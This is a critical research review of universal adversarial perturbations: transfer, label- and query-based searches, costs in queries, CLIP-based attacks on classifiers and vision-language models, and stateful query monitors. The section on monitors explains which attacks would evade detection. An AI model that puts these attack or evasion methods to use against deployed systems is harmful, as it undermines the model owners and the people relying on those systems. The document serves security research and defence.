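In most transfer experiments, the attacker computes the perturbation with the kind of images the target classifies. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) instead trained a generator on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and used it to attack ImageNet classifiers. The generator alters each image within the budget. It is fixed after training, but the pattern it adds varies from image to image, so the attack isn't strictly a universal perturbation and has an advantage over methods that must use one pattern for every image.

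The generator is trained to maximise the cross-entropy of a′ − a, the difference between the surrogate's logits for the altered image (a′) and the clean one (a). The usual attack maximises the cross-entropy of a′ alone. In an invented example with three classes, the clean logits are 8, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Before the generator has learned anything, the altered image has the same logits. The surrogate then gives the correct class a probability of 0.997, and the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.003. In the new loss, the differences are all zero, so each class gets a probability of one third and the gradient is −0.67. The generator therefore gets a strong training signal even from images that the surrogate classifies confidently. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the training images, the new loss raised transfer to four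 other networks by 7 to 9 points.

The abstract reports success rates of about 99% at a budget of 10. Rates that high come from white-box attacks and from transfer between the two VGG networks. From VGG-19 to ResNet-152, the success rate was 41.0% for the generator trained on paintings, 42.6% for comics and 53.0% for ImageNet. The generator's training images clearly aren't decisive, but the surrogate in these tests was trained on ImageNet, as the targets were.

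Naseer and colleagues also removed that link. Their surrogate was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table shows the fooling ratios, in per cent, on three ImageNet classifiers.

| Training images | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 10 | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 10 | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
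| Comics | 10 | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 32 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 32 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |
| Comics | 32 | 87.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

An attacker with only X-rays and an X-ray model would do about 4 points better than noise on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at the usual budget. DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three networks to fool, even though it has the same architecture as the surrogate. A shared architecture evidently helps little when the two networks have learned different tasks from different images.

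In their conclusion, Naseer and colleagues cite success rates of about 88% and 72% for this setting. Those figures match the results at a budget of 32, where noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61% of images.

### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

All the transfer results above count any change in the prediction as a success. Moving images into a sink class is harder, because the hidden network must make one particular mistake. Suppose that a perturbation computed to reach "sea lion" raises the "sea lion" logit by 12 and the "brain coral" logit by 5 on the surrogate. On the hidden network, the same perturbation might raise "sea lion" by 6 and "brain coral" by 8. An image whose correct class led both by 5 is now classified as brain coral, which counts towards the fooling ratio even though the image did not reach the sink class.

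The attacker can therefore tolerate large differences between the networks if any error will do, but not if the hidden network has to predict the sink class. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2020 method moved relatively few images into its sink class on most hidden networks, and more when the hidden network belonged to the surrogate's family. They add that researchers rarely study this kind of transfer. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, examined transfer only for perturbations that could cause any error, although T-UAP moved an average of 66.6% of images into the sink class on the surrogate itself, across ten choices of class.

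### Shared data, sibling networks and unequal budgets

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what each assumes the attacker knows. One criterion was the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data. Most transfer attacks assume complete overlap, either because the attacker has images from the same distribution or because the surrogate was trained on such images. Suya and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker has plenty of somewhat similar data, but they found no attack designed for that case.

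In both VGG-19 comparisons, the surrogates and targets were trained on ImageNet, so the comparisons measure whether weaknesses carry over between architectures when everything else is the same. The ChexNet results suggest that a privately trained classifier is harder to attack, as do the weak results of GD-UAP and the boundary-based algorithm on Caltech101 classifiers. Huan and co-authors, who ran the Caltech101 tests in 2020, proposed their own data-free attack for this setting, in which the attacker has neither the target nor its training data.

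Including networks from the same family as the surrogate also raises the averages. SGA-UAP with the cross-entropy loss averages 59.2% when it transfers from VGG-19 to the four other networks, but 47.8% when VGG-16 is excluded. Many published averages, like those for PSP-UAP, also include the surrogate itself.

Budgets also vary, and a higher one can change the conclusion. RHP appears ineffective against the best adversarially trained models at a budget of 16 but quite dangerous at 32. A comparison with noise is essential at large budgets, because noise alone changes many predictions.

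Suya and colleagues add that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that used less information. When they gave the older attacks the same information, some claims of superiority no longer held. They also recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of an equal number of steps. That would be a useful test for SGA-UAP, because each of its steps computes two to four times as many gradients as a step of SPGD.

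### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Very little of this evidence concerns vision transformers. The methods of Hashemi, Li, Naseer and their colleagues date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers were only beginning to use transformers for images. The main tests of SGA-UAP use only convolutional networks.

The few available figures, for PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP on DeiT3, reverse the survey's rule. PSP-UAP fooled DeiT3 more often with a perturbation computed on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B than with one computed on DeiT3 itself. The DeiT3 perturbation fooled DeiT3 at a rate near that of noise, but transferred moderately well to the older convolutional networks.

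These figures all come from one transformer and from losses designed for convolutional layers, so they are weak evidence about transfer between the two kinds of network in general. A fairer test would use a loss on the logits, such as the cosine loss, and measure transfer in both directions.

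## Finding a universal perturbation by querying the target

An attacker who can send images to the target can search for a perturbation on the target itself instead of relying on a surrogate model. Without gradients, they don't know which way to change the perturbation, so they have to propose one, add it to some images and see how the target's outputs change.

The task is hardest when the target returns only the predicted class. A small change to the pattern usually leaves every label as it was, so the attacker can't tell whether it helped. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, solved this by finding the strength at which a pattern of a given shape changes the labels. Suppose one shape changes the labels of three images at strengths of 3, 5 and 9, and another at 4, 4 and 6. The second shape is better because it fools all three images at a strength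 of 6 instead of 9. A slight change of shape usually changes these strengths slightly, which gives the attacker a number to minimise.

Hogan and Kailkhura then alter the shape at random, measure how the required length changes, and move towards shapes that need a shorter length. Because the length that fools every image was difficult to minimise, they instead minimised either a combination of the images' separate lengths or the length that fools a chosen share of the images.

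They tested the method on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The fooling ratio on 1,000 images reached 100% when they made the pattern strong enough, which showed that an attacker can find a universal perturbation from labels alone. However, the network was only 82.5% accurate, well short of the "state-of-the-art" classifiers in the paper's abstract, and the authors don't report how many queries or images the search used.

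### Choosing stripes by counting label changes

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran a label-only search on ImageNet classifiers in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*. Their method, DUAttack, builds the perturbation from diagonal stripes, because the first layers of convolutional networks are sensitive to stripes. At each step, it picks a random diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel and forms two candidates, one with the line's values raised and one with them lowered. It adds each candidate to the images, counts how many predictions change, and keeps the one that changes more.

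One line covers only 224 of an image's 150,528 values, so changing it alone would rarely change a label. Later steps can also cancel earlier ones. DUAttack therefore keeps a running record of past changes and adds 0.9 times that record to each new step, a technique called momentum. The two candidates then differ by more than one line, which presumably makes the counts more informative.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, this search had a success rate of 83.1%, compared with 68.4% for a standard evolutionary search and 44.9% for random changes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the momentum.

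With 500 images and 1,000 steps, DUAttack fooled VGG-16 on 77.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly. With the same 500 images and full access to the weights, the boundary-based algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 57.8%, and the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 56.4%. Both were weak baselines by 2020, and the boundary-based algorithm does much better with 10,000 images.

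Wu and colleagues also used an unusual limit on the perturbation's size. They capped its Euclidean length at about 3,900, the length of a pattern with every value at ±10, so individual values could exceed 10 if others stayed below it. The fooling rate depended heavily on this length. The VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 43.1% of images at a length of 3,912, but on only 8.0% at 1,123.

Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results don't support their argument that searching on the target avoids the drop in success rate when a pattern is transferred from another model. The table gives success rates in per cent for patterns found by querying each target and for the pattern found by querying VGG-16.

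| Target | Found by querying the target | Found by querying VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 34.6 | 36.7 |

In every case, the attacker would have done slightly better with the pattern from VGG-16. The search evidently did little to adapt the pattern to the network it was querying. The striped shape probably accounts for much of the effect, as it did for the random stripes of Li, Bai and colleagues.

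Wu and colleagues' main evidence for querying the target comes from a tutorial digit classifier that they ran on Microsoft's Azure service. DUAttack, their query-based attack, fooled it on 83.1% of images, while a boundary-based perturbation computed on a small surrogate network fooled it on 56.2%. The two attacks differed in algorithm as well as in access to the target, so the gap may not come from querying alone.

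### A new image for every query

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient from them. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, used the cross-entropy loss, L. To find out whether to move the perturbation v in some direction z, they measure the loss a small step μ to either side:

slope ≈ [ L(x + v + μz) − L(x + v − μz) ] / 2μ

If the two losses are 2.3 and 2.1 and μ is 0.1, the slope is 1.0, so moving v along z should raise the loss. Repeating this for many directions and averaging the results gives an estimate of the gradient.

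An attack on a single image has to make all these measurements on that image, so it sends the target thousands of near copies. A universal attack is meant to raise the average loss over all images. The slope measured on any randomly chosen image is a noisy estimate of the slope of that average, so the attacker can use each image once and then discard it, because the noise averages out over many images.

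Willmott and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. The first, YOQT ("You Only Query Twice"), makes both measurements on the same image and never uses that image again. The comparison doesn't work with one query per image, because the two losses would come from different images, whose differences would usually hide the effect of the small step.

Their other attack, YOQO, therefore ranks candidate patterns instead of estimating slopes. It draws a set of candidates at random, scores each on its own batch of new images, and then draws the next set from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. Because it uses only the ranking, a batch with an extreme loss does limited harm.

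Both attacks also reduce the number of values to search by repeating a small tile across the image. On ImageNet, the tile had 27 values for YOQO and 192 for YOQT. A smaller tile makes the search easier but rules out more patterns. The table gives success rates in per cent on correctly classified images, after a search with 40,000 images at a budget of 12.75.

| Network | One query per image | Two queries per image |
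|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 67.5 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0 | 64.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4 | 64.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.0 | 45.8 |

The attacks succeeded on most images for every network except Inception-v3. Willmott and colleagues call them the first universal attacks to work entirely through queries, but Hogan and Kailkhura had already published such an attack, as had Wu and colleagues, and those earlier attacks needed only labels. The count of 40,000 images excludes the extra queries an attacker would need to tune the settings, which Willmott and colleagues chose by grid search.

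Moving images into a sink class took far more queries. On ResNet-50, YOQT needed 4 million queries to reach success rates of 44% to 52%, depending on the class. The abstract gives 66% for ImageNet, but that figure matches the result for handwritten digits. YOQO reached 20.6% after 40 million queries. Willmott and colleagues say they had about 14 million extra images for these attacks, so YOQO must have reused images in that run, unless they counted altered copies as new. They concede that so many queries are impractical.

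### Searching a pattern generator with four settings

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, reduced the search much further. They noticed that universal perturbations look like procedural noise, the computer-generated textures used in films and games. Their version of Perlin noise, one kind of procedural noise, has only four settings: horizontal scale, vertical scale, amount of fine detail, and the frequency of a sine function that turns the texture into bands. Gabor noise, another kind, consists of many small striped patches and was somewhat less effective.

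Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the settings with the largest expected improvement under that model. The search uses only the predicted class.

They measured success by the error rate on perturbed images, which includes images that the network already misclassified without the perturbation. The table gives this rate on Inception-v3 at a budget of 16.

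| Pattern | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3 |
| Random noise, median | 27.0 |
| Perlin noise with random settings, median | 57.7 |
| Perlin noise with random settings, best of 1,000 | 73.2 |
| Perlin noise chosen with 50 images | 71.4 |
| Perlin noise chosen with 500 images | 72.9 |

A typical Perlin pattern raised the error rate by 35 points without any search. Choosing the settings with 50 images added another 14 points, and using 500 images hardly improved on that.

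The optimiser mattered little. With random settings, 2% of the patterns produced an error rate of about 70% or more, so the best of 50 random patterns would probably do almost as well as the optimised one. The abstract's figure of fewer than ten queries per successful attack refers to attacks on individual images with access to the probabilities, not to this search.

The patterns also worked on other networks. The one that reached 73.2% on Inception-v3 raised the error rate on VGG-19 from 29.4% to 86.7%. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it raised the rate from 20.1% to 45.9%. The method is limited to perturbations that the generator can produce, however many queries the attacker makes.

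### Evolutionary search

In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to search over all the pixel values of the perturbation. The algorithm starts with 50 random patterns and scores each by how many images it causes the network to misclassify, minus a penalty if the pattern is too strong. High-scoring patterns are more likely to become parents. Each value in a new pattern comes from one of two parents, chosen at random, and the algorithm replaces a few values with new random ones. The limit on strength tightens over 64 generations. The search uses a batch of 64 images, which changes every four generations to keep the patterns from overfitting.

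The score depends only on the network's outputs, so the search needs no weights or gradients. It does need a range for each pixel value, which comes from the standard deviation of that value across the training images. An attacker without those images could probably estimate the range from other photographs.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on GoogLeNet and also tested the resulting perturbation on two other networks. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The last result is a rare example of a universal perturbation transferring from a convolutional network to a transformer, but the paper doesn't report how much random noise of the same strength would lower accuracy.

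That omission matters because the initial random pattern was already effective. In the example that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate was 51.6% in the first generation and 54.7% in the last, which correspond to 33 and 35 images in a batch of 64. The search mainly made the pattern weaker, reducing its length from about 110 to 40 on the network's input scale without losing its effect. An earlier evolutionary method had lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a much more visible pattern.

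### What a search costs in queries and images

To score a candidate perturbation, the attacker adds it to a set of images and sends them all to the target. The number of queries is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of images, so trying 100 Perlin patterns on 50 images takes 5,000 queries. Co and colleagues report that their search settled within 100 queries, but they count each evaluation on the whole set of images as one query.

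Wu and colleagues don't report how many queries they used. Their settings imply 1,000 steps with two candidates each, and testing those 2,000 candidates on 500 images would take up to a million queries. Wang and colleagues test 50 candidates in each of 64 generations on 64 images, which comes to 204,800 queries. The table excludes queries for tuning and for predictions on clean images.

| Search | Output used | Images | Queries per image | Total queries |
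|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Predicted class | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Right or wrong | 1,024 | 200 | 204,800 |
| Willmott and colleagues, YOQT | Loss | 40,000 | 2 | 80,000 |
| Willmott and colleagues, YOQO | Loss | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Co and colleagues, larger set | Predicted class | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Co and colleagues, smaller set | Predicted class | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

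An attacker without access to the weights therefore needs images again. GD-UAP and its successors can leave real photographs out of the loss because they use the network's activations and gradients. A query attacker sees only the outputs, and learns how well a pattern works by trying it on images.

With only 32 images, Wu and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on more than half of the test images, and the same pattern fooled ResNet-50 on more than 30%. But all the searches on ImageNet classifiers used ImageNet photographs, so they don't show how well an attacker would do with unrelated images. Willmott and colleagues point out that their sink-class attack needs no true labels and can use any images. For their digit classifier, they added images from a larger collection of handwritten characters.

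A Perlin pattern with random settings requires no weights, images or queries. But without images to test it on, the attacker can't tell whether the pattern is one of the good ones.

### What the model's owner can detect

A company that hosts a classifier can keep a record of the images each user sends. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses such a record to detect attacks in progress. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. The system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same user and flags the new query if their average distance from it is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

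They tested the monitor on two attacks that compute a perturbation for a single image. One made an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms, and the other made 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both triggered an average of one alarm every 51 queries, about as often as the design allows, because the monitor clears the record after each alarm and needs 50 earlier queries for the next. If the owner closes the account at each alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts for one adversarial image. Attackers who disguised their queries by rotating, shifting or brightening the images still triggered at least 100 alarms on average.

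The low number of alarms per query is also a weakness. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a competing monitor, argues that the method detects only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with many accounts can keep attacking.

Chen and colleagues didn't test their monitor on universal attacks, but it would probably catch those that send many versions of each image. DUAttack sends up to 2,000, far more than the 50 that the monitor needs. However, the monitor would have to keep a long enough record of past queries. If the attacker tries each candidate perturbation on all 500 images before moving to the next, 50 near copies of one image appear only after about 25,000 queries. A monitor that kept just the last 10,000 queries would have about 20 near copies of each image.

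YOQO and YOQT should escape this monitor, since neither sends 50 near copies of any image. Willmott and colleagues designed them to avoid detection but didn't test them against any monitor. A stricter rule could still catch YOQT. According to *AdvQDet* (2024), stateful detectors look for the single most similar earlier query. YOQT's second query on each image would closely match its first, whereas YOQO queries each image only once.

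A stricter rule also flags more innocent users, because some will send the same photograph twice. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off is inherent in the approach and derives upper limits on the detection rate.

The owner could look for other signs, such as 40,000 queries from a new account or the same faint pattern on many different photographs. None of these papers tests such a monitor. Comparing queries can't detect a transfer attack, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker searches offline. It also can't detect a query attacker who has finished searching, since they can add the perturbation to new photographs that don't resemble any earlier query.

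## Using a public image-text model in place of the target

A transfer attack avoids query monitoring but needs a suitable surrogate, and in most earlier tests the surrogate was trained on the same photographs as the target. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead used one public model as the surrogate for classifiers of four datasets. Their method, UnivIntruder, also attempts a harder task than most transfer attacks because the attacker chooses a sink class in advance.

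The public model is CLIP, which was trained on a very large number of captioned web images. Its image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for text. The higher the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, the better the image matches the text.

### How class names replace the target

CLIP can act as a classifier for any set of named classes. It compares a photograph with texts such as "a photo of a hen" and "a photo of a barrel" and picks the most similar text. An attacker who knows the target's class names can therefore use CLIP as a stand-in, without needing a copy of the target network or labelled examples of its classes.

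UnivIntruder doesn't compare the perturbed image with these texts directly. It takes a public image x with label y and compares two changes:

D_image = E_I(x̂) − E_I(x)  and  D_c = E_T(c) − E_T(y)

E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders, x̂ is the perturbed image, and c is the name of one of the target's classes. The logit for class c is the cosine similarity between D_image and D_c. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sink class's probability.

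Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the perturbation moves the embedding of a bus picture from (1, 4) to (4, 5), a change of (3, 1). If the text embedding changes by (4, 1) from "bus" to "hen" and by (1, 4) from "bus" to "cup", the image change has a similarity of 0.997 to the "hen" change and 0.537 to the "cup" change. With only these two classes, "hen" gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.49.

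Subtracting the clean embedding helps remove peculiarities of the public images. If a bluish tint adds (0, 2) to both image embeddings in the example, the change is still (3, 1). Without the subtraction, the optimisation could use part of the budget to correct the tint, which would be useless on other images. The tint cancels exactly only if it shifts both embeddings equally, which is only approximately true of a non-linear encoder.

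The method also slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the perturbed images, flips half of them, and blanks out three random rectangles in each. The table shows how much each component contributes on ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 32. It gives the percentage of images that the classifiers assigned to the sink class.

| Version | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6 | 65.8 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
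| Embeddings instead of changes | 66.8 | 45.1 | 70.7 | 48.7 |
| Sink class's name only | 20.4 | 16.3 | 25.0 | 13.6 |
| No transformations | 2.4 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

CLIP alone is therefore not enough. Without the transformations, the perturbation mostly fits CLIP and hardly transfers. Leaving out the other class names also greatly weakens the attack, presumably because an image that moves closer to "hen" can then move just as close to "partridge". When Xu and colleagues used CLIP as the surrogate for three earlier attacks, the best averaged only 28.2%.

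### What the attacker still needs

The paper's abstract describes the attack as relying only on CLIP and public datasets, but the full list is slightly longer:

- the weights of CLIP's two encoders, which anyone can download
- the names of the target's classes, including the sink class
- a large set of public images, each with a text label
- the image size that the target uses and a general idea of its task

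The class names need not be exact. Replacing them with descriptions, such as "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", lowered success by less than 5 points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant names had little effect. A model owner therefore gains little by publishing vague class names.

The public images need not show the target's classes either. For the attack on ImageNet classifiers, Xu and colleagues used ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, after removing ImageNet's own classes. For the attack on Caltech-101, they used ImageNet images and do not describe removing Caltech-101's classes. The sink class in that attack was "barrel", which is also an ImageNet class.

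### Results by dataset and target

An attack succeeds here if the target assigns the perturbed image to the sink class. The success rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was below 1%, so the test must have left out images that already belonged to the sink class. Random noise can explain high fooling ratios at large budgets, but it can't explain high success rates here because it would rarely send images to one chosen class. The table shows average success rates in per cent at a budget of 32.

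| Target's dataset | Public images | Sink class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ship | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | bicycle | 94.5 |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet | barrel | 85.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21K, reduced | hen | 67.1 |

The sink classes for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were favourable choices. Success on ImageNet averaged about 59% across five sink classes, ranging from 23.0% for "Labrador retriever" to 69.7% for "hen". (The "hen" figure differs from the table's because it averages over families of networks.) On CIFAR-100, "road" reached only 40.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by features, such as colour, that are hard to imitate with a perturbation. Competition from ImageNet's many other dog breeds probably also lowers the Labrador figure.

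On Swin, a family of vision transformers, the target class "hen" was among the five highest-scoring classes for 99.7% of perturbed images but was the top class for only 40.8%.

The next table gives the percentage of images classified as "hen" under UnivIntruder and CGNC at budgets of 32 and 16. CGNC is an earlier attack that trains a generator on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and produces a new perturbation for each image.

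| Target family | UnivIntruder, 32 | CGNC, 32 | UnivIntruder, 16 | CGNC, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2 | 80.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| VGG | 65.8 | 80.8 | 30.6 | 42.8 |
| MobileNet | 85.1 | 85.0 | 49.4 | 41.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 11.8 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 | 88.4 | 38.1 | 50.7 |
| ViT | 63.4 | 27.5 | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Swin | 40.8 | 49.1 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Average | 69.7 | 66.9 | 30.4 | 28.5 |

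CGNC's surrogate learned from the target's training data, and CGNC can adapt to each image. UnivIntruder has neither advantage but does slightly better on average. Among transformers, its lead is clearest on ViT, perhaps because the CLIP image encoder that Xu and colleagues used is also a ViT.

### The budget and what people can see

These results are hard to compare with earlier ones because they use a perturbation budget of 32, more than three times the usual 10. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96.3% at a budget of 32 to 92.9% at 24 and 71.1% at 16. On ImageNet, halving the budget to 16 cut the success rate by more than half, and the paper gives no ImageNet result at 10.

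Xu and colleagues call a perturbation limit of 32 a standard setting for transfer attacks, citing RHP and the generators trained on paintings, among others. But RHP mainly targeted defended networks, and the best-known results for the generators use a limit of 10.

With a limit on Euclidean length instead, success on ImageNet was 46.1%. The limit was 20, presumably for pixel values between 0 and 1, which equals 5,100 on the scale of 0 to 255. A pattern with every value at ±16 is longer, at about 6,200. The shorter pattern may have done better because, as with DUAttack, some values could exceed the usual limit.

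To test visibility, Xu and colleagues showed ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness 100 perturbed images at different budgets. At a budget of 16, the volunteers rated nearly all the images as normal and found no visible perturbation in 64.5% of them. At 32, they could see most of the perturbations, though they rated only 32.7% of the images as abnormal. Their accuracy in naming the objects fell by less than 10%. Ten experts are a small and unusual sample, and people who don't expect an attack might notice less. Still, at the budget of 16, where the images looked normal, only about 30% of ImageNet images reached the sink class.

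### Defences

Adversarial training helped considerably. Xu and colleagues tested 13 CIFAR-10 defences that rely on it, apparently at a budget of 32, and the models assigned 15% to 30% of perturbed images to the sink class. Those figures understate the harm, because the models classified only 56% to 64% of perturbed images correctly, compared with 84% to 96% of clean ones. On eight robust ImageNet models, the sink-class rate was 6% to 12%.

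Other defences clean the image or adjust the network when an image arrives. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. On ImageNet, it lowered sink-class success from 79.1% to 18.7% and accuracy on clean images by about 6 points, but the classifier correctly labelled only 27.4% of the perturbed images after this treatment. TPAP reduced success to 0.6%, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 32.4% on clean images and slightly on perturbed ones, so it mostly replaced one wrong label with another.

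Xu and colleagues also tried to detect perturbed images by checking whether small transformations changed their CLIP embeddings more than usual. The results for clean and perturbed images overlapped, which is unsurprising because training had already made the perturbation robust to such transformations.

On several commercial image-search and vision-language services, the same approach at a budget of 16 steered more than half of the outputs towards the sink class. These rates are not comparable with those for classifiers, because the researchers also counted as successes answers that named both the original object and the sink class, and search results that were only related to the sink class. The researchers informed the services' operators.

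### Attacking image-text models themselves

UnivIntruder uses an image-text model to attack ordinary classifiers. Other researchers have computed universal perturbations on public image-text models to attack models of the same general kind. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used up to 64 public CLIP encoders as surrogates. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) introduced HRA in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. HRA uses one surrogate at a time but also changes a word in the text.

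| Attack | Budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder | 32 or 16 | The target predicts the sink class |
| X-Transfer | 12 | Relative fall in the score for the task |
| HRA | 12, plus one word | The correct match is no longer ranked first |

X-Transfer measures success as the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 15% counts as 75% success. HRA's main measure is for retrieval, where a model has to find the caption for an image or the image for a caption. A model that ranks the correct caption second among thousands counts as fooled, even if the first caption fits the image almost as well. Unlike UnivIntruder's measure, neither of these requires a particular wrong answer, so the results are not comparable with UnivIntruder's.

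X-Transfer applies the cosine loss of Zhang, Benz and colleagues to the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images instead of their logits. Since using all 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, Huang and colleagues choose a few at a time according to

score = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remains on encoder i, so it is high when the perturbation does not yet fool that encoder. The second term is larger for encoders that the method has rarely chosen, where nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen encoder i and n is the total number of choices. After 100 choices, an encoder with R = 0.6 that has been chosen 50 times scores 1.03. One with R = 0.4 and only 10 choices scores 1.36, so the method chooses it first.

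The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy, as a percentage, when nine other CLIP encoders classified images from eight datasets by comparing each image with the class names.

| Perturbation | Surrogates available | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, from an ImageNet classifier | 1 | 40.7 |
| TRM-UAP, from an ImageNet classifier | 1 | 42.0 |
| X-Transfer's loss, one CLIP encoder | 1 | 48.4 |
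| X-Transfer | 16 | 69.2 |
| X-Transfer | 32 | 73.6 |
| X-Transfer | 64 | 75.6 |

A single CLIP surrogate gave only a modest advantage over the two data-free perturbations from ImageNet classifiers. Most of the gain came from using several surrogates. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, so the selection rule added only about 2 points.

None of the nine targets was among the 64 surrogates, but four were trained on the same dataset as some of the surrogates, in some cases with the same training method. OpenAI trained the other five targets on a private dataset.

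The perturbations also affected language models that use CLIP-type encoders to process images. With 64 surrogates, the quality score for image captions fell by 25% to 64%, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy on questions about images fell by 4% to 67%.

### Separating the image perturbation from the changed word

HRA learns its image perturbation from a surrogate model and Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. It pushes the surrogate's features for each perturbed image away from those for the clean image and its caption. At each step, it combines the current gradient with the previous one and estimates of the next few. This raised the rate of failed image searches by 0.3 to 6 percentage points compared with ordinary momentum, depending on the target model.

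To choose the replacement word, HRA masks each word in the training captions and measures how much the text's features change. It then inserts the most influential words into other captions and keeps those that do the most damage. In an attack, the chosen word replaces the most important word in the caption.

The table gives separate results for the two parts of the attack when the surrogate is a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Each result is the percentage of cases in which the attack made the target fail to rank the correct image first for a caption. ALBEF and TCL are image-text models but not versions of CLIP.

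| Target | Image perturbation only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 88.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 61.6 | 85.7 |
| ALBEF | 21.2 | 58.0 | 70.3 |
| TCL | 24.4 | 69.1 | 77.0 |

Against ALBEF and TCL, changing one word harmed search far more than perturbing every image. Removing the most important word would make the search harder whatever replaced it, and Zhang, Bai and Huang don't compare their replacement with an arbitrary word. The combined figures are therefore weak evidence about universal image perturbations, especially if the attacker controls only the image.

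Captioning gives a cleaner comparison because the attacker has no input caption to alter. HRA lowered the caption score of the BLIP model from 131.4 to 106.6, a drop of 19% on X-Transfer's measure. On the same image collection and at the same budget, X-Transfer lowered the score of the related model BLIP2 by 19% with one surrogate and by 64% with 64 surrogates. The targets differ, but the result again suggests that adding surrogates helps more than refining the optimiser.

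Later work uses similar public surrogates to attack models that take several images at once. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) perturbs only some of the images and trains the perturbations to draw the model's attention away from the clean ones.

### A solution or a new dependence?

For classifiers of everyday objects, UnivIntruder removes the need for much of what earlier attackers required. It uses no weights or outputs from the target, none of the target's training images, and no surrogate trained on them. It relies instead on CLIP, which learned to recognize objects such as hens and bicycles from billions of captioned images. The attack therefore still depends on a similar model and that model's training data, but CLIP is free to download, so this is little obstacle to an attacker who knows the target's classes.

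Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognises 83 celebrities, and found that CLIP couldn't represent them well enough from their names. They replaced each name with photographs of the person from the classifier's own training data. Four photographs per person gave a success rate above 90%, but this meant the attack needed target data again. The attack also used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 other photographs of faces, and warped the perturbation to fit each face, so the pattern was no longer completely fixed.

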